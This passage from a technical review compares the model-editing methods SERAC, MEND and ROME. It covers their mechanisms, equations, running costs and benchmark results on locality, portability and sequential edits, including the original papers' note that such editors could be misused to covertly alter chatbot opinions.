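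A capable base model can follow most factual edits with a well-designed prompt, so the 2022 ablation is no longer a general argument for a separate model. The remaining advantages of a counterfactual model are that it can serve several base models and takes little compute to run.

### Reuse and running cost

Because SERAC's training never involves the base model, the same editor can be used with several base models. Mitchell and colleagues applied their trained editors to T5 models of various sizes without retraining. ES stayed above 0.99 on QA and above 0.92 on QA-hard, with drawdown below 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. This is expected, because the base model affects ES only when the classifier misses an in-scope input.

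A counterfactual model can be reused only where the task and output format are the same. One that labels claims true or false cannot write a chatbot's replies. Mitchell and colleagues say one editor can serve different architectures, but they tested only T5 models. UniEdit offers some support for their claim, since it used OPT-125M as the counterfactual model for three base models from different families.

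They also measured the time and memory needed to process one input after ten edits.

| Setting | Base model alone | SERAC, out of scope | SERAC, in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 87 ms, 2.96 GB | 92 ms, 3.47 GB | 31 ms, 3.46 GB |
| FC | 7 ms, 0.44 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB | 19 ms, 1.18 GB |
| ConvSent | 182 ms, 0.38 GB | 183 ms, 1.00 GB | 185 ms, 1.01 GB |

On QA, an out-of-scope question takes 5 milliseconds longer than with the base model alone because the classifier has to run first. An in-scope question takes about a third of the original time because T5-small answers it and T5-large does not run. SERAC is therefore faster on average than the base model alone once about 8 percent of questions fall under an edit. The other two tests show no such saving because their counterfactual models are as large as their base models. Memory use also more than doubles on those tests, but it rises by only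 17 percent on QA, where the counterfactual model is smaller. Nearly all of the extra memory holds the classifier and the counterfactual model.

Editors that prompt the base model do not need a second answering model, but the base model must process a longer text for every in-scope input. The VICE paper acknowledges this drawback.

SERAC is fast, but on in-scope inputs the user gets the knowledge and fluency of the small model. Suppose an edit names a new prime minister and someone asks where the prime minister went to university. The edit supplies only the name. T5-large may have learned where that person studied, but T5-small has to answer, and it has far less capacity for such facts. Portability questions test for this weakness.

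The original experiments give little evidence about fluency, because the QA answers are only a few words long and the dialogue test uses base and counterfactual models of the same size. If a 90-million-parameter model answered for a modern chatbot, users would probably notice the change in quality whenever an edited topic came up. Mitchell and colleagues accept that some uses may need larger components, which would reduce the savings.

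### Changing a chatbot's opinions

ConvSent edits show that the counterfactual model can follow a description of behaviour as well as a corrected answer. The first topic Mitchell and colleagues tried was bananas. Before any edit, BlenderBot-90M said of them, "they're one of my favorite foods". After the edit "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative", it replied, "i don't like bananas. they're too sweet for me".

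They then made the chatbot positive about vaccines, a topic absent from the editor's training data. Nearly all of the ten sample replies before the edit were hostile or doubtful, such as "i think they're bad. i don't trust them". The ten replies after it all leaned positive, but they were not always coherent. In one, the chatbot called vaccines a good thing and then added "i don't agree with them". In another, it said "i'm not sure what you mean by positive", although the user had only asked what it thought of vaccines. The word "positive" came from the edit, which the counterfactual model had evidently treated as part of the conversation.

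Mitchell and colleagues note that such an edit might help public health by reducing vaccine hesitancy, but they warn that the same method could spread propaganda. An oppressive government could require companies to edit their chatbots' replies on political or cultural topics. Because a trained SERAC editor works with new models, someone with bad intentions could also apply it to a newly released open model with almost no preparation. Someone inspecting the base model's weights would not find the change. They could read it in plain text in the edit memory, but only if they had access to the whole system. Editors that prompt the base model make this misuse even easier because they don't need a trained counterfactual model.

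## How SERAC compares with MEND and ROME

MEND and ROME both edit the base model's weights. MEND learns from sample edits how to change them, while ROME calculates the change using a theory of where language models store facts.

### How MEND computes an edit

Like fine-tuning, MEND starts from the gradient for a single correction. For a layer whose weight matrix has d rows and d columns, the gradient contains d² numbers, or 100 million when d is 10,000. A network that took all of them as input would be far too large. Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that, for each token of text, the gradient is a rank-one matrix, the product of two vectors of length d. These are u, the layer's input, and δ, which gives the effect on the loss of small changes to the layer's output. Together they contain only 20,000 numbers.

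MEND's editor network g converts these two vectors into two new ones, and MEND builds the weight update from those:

$$\nabla_W L=\sum_i \delta_i u_i^{\top},\qquad (\tilde u_i,\tilde\delta_i)=g(u_i,\delta_i),\qquad \tilde W=W-\alpha\sum_i\tilde\delta_i\tilde u_i^{\top}$$

The sums run over the tokens i, and α is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. Before training, g returns its inputs unchanged, so MEND starts out close to ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step applies a sample edit and then lowers the loss

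$$L=-0.1\,\log p_e(y'\mid x')+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{base}(\cdot\mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_e(\cdot\mid x_{loc})\bigr)$$

where p_base and p_e are the model's predictions before and after the edit. The logarithm rewards the new answer y′ to a rephrased question x′. The KL term penalises any change in the predictions for x_loc, an input drawn at random. When there are several edits, MEND calculates an update for each and adds them together.

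### How ROME computes an edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) after an experiment on where GPT models recall facts. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added random noise to the representation of the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the model's original internal states one at a time. Restoring one in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, contributed far more to this effect than the attention layers, which combine information across tokens.

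ROME therefore treats one feed-forward weight matrix W in the middle of the model as a store of facts. A key vector k represents the subject, and multiplying it by W retrieves a value vector that holds what the model knows about that subject. To edit a fact, ROME first computes the subject's key k\*, averaging over about 50 random openings placed before the name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty in this search keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" roughly as they were, so that the subject doesn't turn into a different kind of thing. Finally, ROME changes the matrix:

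$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, and ROME uses it to find the change that causes the smallest squared error on the other stored pairs. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times k\*ᵀC⁻¹k.

Singh notes later research in which editing layers that the noise experiment does not single out often worked just as well, so a successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to make many corrections. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. For example, changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's best-known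 landmark.

### What each editor needs

| | SERAC | MEND | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Train a classifier and a counterfactual model on sample edits | Train an editor network on sample edits, separately for each base model | Estimate C from a sample of text, separately for each base model |
| Access to the base model | Inputs and outputs | Weights and gradients | Weights, internal states and gradients |
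| Work per edit | Store the text | Compute one gradient and transform it | Search for v\*, then apply the formula |
| Form of the edit | Any text | An input and its new output | A subject, a relation and a new object |
| Extra work per question | Run the classifier | None | None |

SERAC takes the longest of the three to train. Yao and colleagues needed over 36 hours on three V100 GPUs to train it, and over 7 hours to train MEND on zsRE. ROME needs no training, but they warn that estimating its covariance matrix C can take hours or even days.

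The order changes once preparation is complete. Ten CounterFact edits to GPT-J took 0.5 seconds with MEND, 5.3 with SERAC and 147 with ROME. SERAC's figure probably includes set-up, since storing ten short texts should take almost no time. ROME's time depends heavily on the implementation and hardware. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced ROME's successor MEMIT, reports about 4 seconds per ROME edit on the same model, or 12.3 hours for 10,000 edits, compared with 98 seconds for MEND.

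ROME's formula also fails if C has no inverse. Yao and colleagues found this with OPT-13B. ROME's reliability on zsRE was only 22 percent for that model, but 99 percent for the larger GPT-NeoX-20B.

### The 2022 comparison with MEND

Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with MEND, fine-tuning, ENN (Editable Neural Networks) and the lookup baseline that returns stored answers word for word. ENN trains the base model in advance so that a little fine-tuning produces a good edit. Each cell in the table below gives edit success, then drawdown.

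| Setting | Fine-tuning | Lookup | ENN | MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.572 / 0.054 | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.786 / 0.354 | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.986 / 0.009 |
| QA-hard | 0.321 / 0.109 | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.509 / 0.453 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.913 / 0.028 |
| FC | 0.601 / 0.002 | 0.565 / 0.01 | 0.594 / 0.042 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.877 / 0.051 |
| ConvSent | – | – | 0.502 / 3.546 | 0.494 / 2.149 | 0.991 / 0 |

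According to the caption, every setting used ten simultaneous edits, but according to the text, ConvSent used five because its longer dialogues take up more memory.

On QA, MEND changed nearly a fifth of the answers it should have left alone. On QA-hard, it changed a quarter of such answers and got fewer than half of the in-scope answers right. On ConvSent, it did worse than making no edit, because its edit success was slightly below the 0.5 an unedited model would score and it substantially altered the chatbot's replies on other topics.

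SERAC had higher drawdown than MEND only on FC. The fact-checker has only two possible answers, so MEND's edit success of 0.598 is not far above guessing, and an editor with so little effect is also unlikely to disturb other claims. SERAC did slightly worse on FC in the comparison of classifiers, and the paper does not explain why, but its edit success was much higher than MEND's in both results.

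"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" introduced both SERAC and the three tests on which it leads by most. All three are well suited to a method that reads the text of an edit. But the five people who developed SERAC had also developed MEND, so they had no obvious reason to set MEND up badly. SERAC also won on QA, a test from earlier work.

"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" also tests up to 75 simultaneous edits on QA. Each editor was trained on batches of one or ten edits and scored by edit success minus drawdown. SERAC's score barely fell at 75 edits, while MEND's drawdown exceeded its edit success.

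This result probably makes MEND look more fragile than it is. The MEND paper trained it on batches of the same size as those in the test. With 75 edits to BART-base, a smaller question-answering model, MEND still had an edit success of 0.78, and accuracy on other questions fell by only about one percentage point. With 125 edits, success was 0.67. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the base models and drawdown measures differ. But MEND evidently handles a large batch better when it has trained on batches of that size, which SERAC does not need to do.

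### Comparisons that include ROME

The SERAC paper cites ROME, which appeared in February 2022, but does not test it. Testing it would have required a different base model, because ROME is suitable only for decoder-only models such as GPT-J, as Yao and colleagues later found. These models generate text without a separate network to read the input, and none of the base models in the SERAC paper is of this type.

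Meng and colleagues compared ROME with MEND on CounterFact, using GPT-2 XL. ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 96.4 percent of rephrasings, against 65.4 percent for MEND. On questions about similar subjects, the old answer stayed more probable 75.4 percent of the time with ROME and 37.9 percent with MEND, compared with 78.1 percent for the unedited model. After MEND changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, for example, the model also described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine. Training MEND on CounterFact raised its score on rephrasings to 97.0 percent but lowered its score on similar subjects to 5.5 percent.

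Yao and colleagues published the first broad comparison of SERAC, MEND and ROME in 2023. They used GPT-J and trained SERAC and MEND on each benchmark's training data. SERAC's counterfactual model had 162 million parameters. All the results are percentages.

| Test | SERAC | MEND | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact: reliability | 99.8 | 73.8 | 99.8 |
| CounterFact: generalization | 99.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 |
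| CounterFact: locality | 98.9 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| zsRE: reliability | 90.2 | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| zsRE: generalization | 90.0 | 97.7 | 94.9 |
| zsRE: locality | 99.9 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Portability: subject's alias | 17.8 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| Portability: reversed relation | 1.3 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| Portability: one further step | 5.5 | 11.3 | 50.9 |

Of the three methods, SERAC did best on CounterFact's rephrasings and changed other answers least on both datasets. Its success with rephrasings did not extend to the fill-in-the-blank prompts that Ma and colleagues tried a year later. SERAC's weaker zsRE scores probably come from the counterfactual model used with GPT-J. With T5-small as the counterfactual model for the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL, SERAC's reliability on zsRE was 99.8 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for MEND.

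The ranking reverses on portability, where ROME answered about half of the questions that required one further step of reasoning and SERAC answered one in eighteen. Yao and colleagues attribute SERAC's low score to both its classifier and its small answering model. ROME's 46.4 percent on reversed relations is surprising, because its developers describe its edits as working in one direction only.

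SERAC outperformed ROME and MEND on two of three harder locality tests. It preserved 99.5 percent of other facts about the edited subject, against 78.9 for ROME and 73.5 for MEND. It also scored 74.8 percent on a commonsense reasoning test, while the models edited with ROME and MEND scored 52.1 and 48.9. But when the researchers placed the edited statement in front of an unrelated question, SERAC's score fell to 39.2 percent, below ROME's 50.4. The statement probably made the whole input appear to fall within the edit's scope.

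### Why two portability results disagree

Later in 2023, a second test seemed to remove ROME's advantage. In *EasyEdit*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented a software library that runs many editors through a common interface, and tested them on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The edits again came from zsRE. The table also includes IKE, the prompt-based editor, and GRACE, which replaces the model's internal state when a new input closely resembles a stored edit.

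| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 99.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 57.8 | 423 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 90.3 | 97.0 | 57.0 | 540 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 57.5 | 588 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 67.6 | 557 |
| GRACE | 99.2 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 426 |

SERAC's portability score is ten times its score on GPT-J, and level with ROME's. Both tests include questions that combine the new fact with another fact, so the type of question cannot explain such a large difference.

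GRACE's scores suggest a better explanation. Its edits had almost no effect on rephrasings, so they probably did not affect questions further from the original wording. It still scored 56.9 on portability, so an unedited Llama 2 would probably score about the same. If so, SERAC, MEND and ROME barely improved the model's answers to these questions, and only IKE improved them substantially.

Why an unedited model does so well is less clear. Giving credit for each correct token of an answer could raise its score, but should then have raised GRACE's generalization score too. The test on GPT-J had no such high minimum score, since two other editors scored below 4 percent on questions with one further step.

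The selection of questions may also have favoured ROME in the GPT-J test. Yao and colleagues kept a question only if the base model already seemed to know the additional fact needed to answer it. They did not check whether SERAC's counterfactual model, which had to answer instead of the base model, also knew that fact.

Fluency here measures how varied the generated text is, so it drops when a model repeats itself. On a similar measure used by Meng and colleagues, unedited GPT models scored above 620 and the most repetitive edited ones scored about 385. SERAC's 423 is therefore poor, and a small answering model would help explain it. But a small model cannot fully explain the low scores in this test, because GRACE did almost as badly with Llama 2 producing the text.

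Software errors can also affect scores from shared libraries. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, left out MEND because it performed unexpectedly badly, probably because of a mistake in the editing library. Singh found that one EasyEdit setting restores the original weights before returning the model, so any text then generated with it comes from an unedited model.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

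SERAC's lead over ROME on CounterFact depended on its training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, trained SERAC and MEND on UniEdit and tested them on CounterFact without further training. They also trained a second version of both on UniEdit plus 512 examples each from CounterFact, zsRE and the multi-step benchmark MQuAKE. The table shows generalization on CounterFact, with the same lenient top-five scoring as in the UniEdit paper.

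| Base model | SERAC | SERAC, added data | MEND | MEND, added data | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 28.9 | 83.8 | 43.3 | 76.7 | 46.7 |
| GPT-J | 43.9 | 69.0 | 41.9 | 73.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 70.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6 | 76.0 | 45.4 | 65.2 | 46.1 |

On GPT-J, SERAC's score was less than half of what it had been in 2023, while ROME's was nearly unchanged. Training SERAC on a small amount of relevant data recovered much of the loss, and it then beat ROME on every base model except GPT-J. The 2023 comparison used GPT-J, the only one of these four models on which ROME does well. Training SERAC still took three to seven days per run on one or two A6000 graphics processors.

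On MQuAKE, whose questions take several steps, SERAC scored 12 to 20 percent without the added data, below the unedited models' 24 to 26 percent. With the added data it scored 46 to 49 percent, still well below MEND's 73 to 79. Chen and colleagues attribute SERAC's result to its small counterfactual model and to its retrieving only one edit at a time. ROME scored about the same as the unedited models on these questions, although it had succeeded in 2023 on questions that took only one further step.

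SERAC's advantage in locality also disappeared on UniEdit. It generalized better, scoring 78 to 83 percent against 68 to 71 for MEND and 58 to 66 for ROME. But it preserved only 84 to 87 percent of the answers it should not have changed, while MEND and ROME both preserved more than 95 percent.

The same experiments weaken the argument that gradients contain too little information for editing. Chen and colleagues built an editor, IBKE, that also starts from the gradient of a single edit. MEND transforms the gradient for each token separately, whereas IBKE first compresses the gradients for the whole edit into a short summary and uses that summary to adjust the update for each token. On UniEdit with GPT-J, IBKE scored 95.9 percent for generalization and 96.3 for locality, compared with 81.6 and 86.3 for SERAC. Some of MEND's failures may therefore come from how it uses the gradient. But IBKE's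 advantage depended on suitable training data. Without the added examples, it scored only 58.3 percent on CounterFact's rephrasings.

SERAC has a clearer advantage over MEND and ROME when edits are made one after another. In the 2023 tests by Yao and colleagues, SERAC remained stable, MEND declined sharply by the tenth edit, and ROME worked well for up to ten edits but had deteriorated by 100. Singh tested ROME again in August 2026. After 25 successive edits to GPT-2 XL, the model had lost all the earlier edits and its locality had fallen to zero. ROME's results on this model were already odd, with only 20 percent of single CounterFact edits succeeding, but the same collapse occurred on GPT-J, where single edits worked.

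MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers, kept every edit and lost no locality at any point Singh recorded on GPT-J, so the collapse is a weakness of ROME and not of weight editing in general. Singh did not test SERAC or MEND this way. For long series of edits, MEMIT is a more serious competitor to SERAC than MEND or ROME, although Yao and colleagues found that its performance also declined after more than 100 edits.
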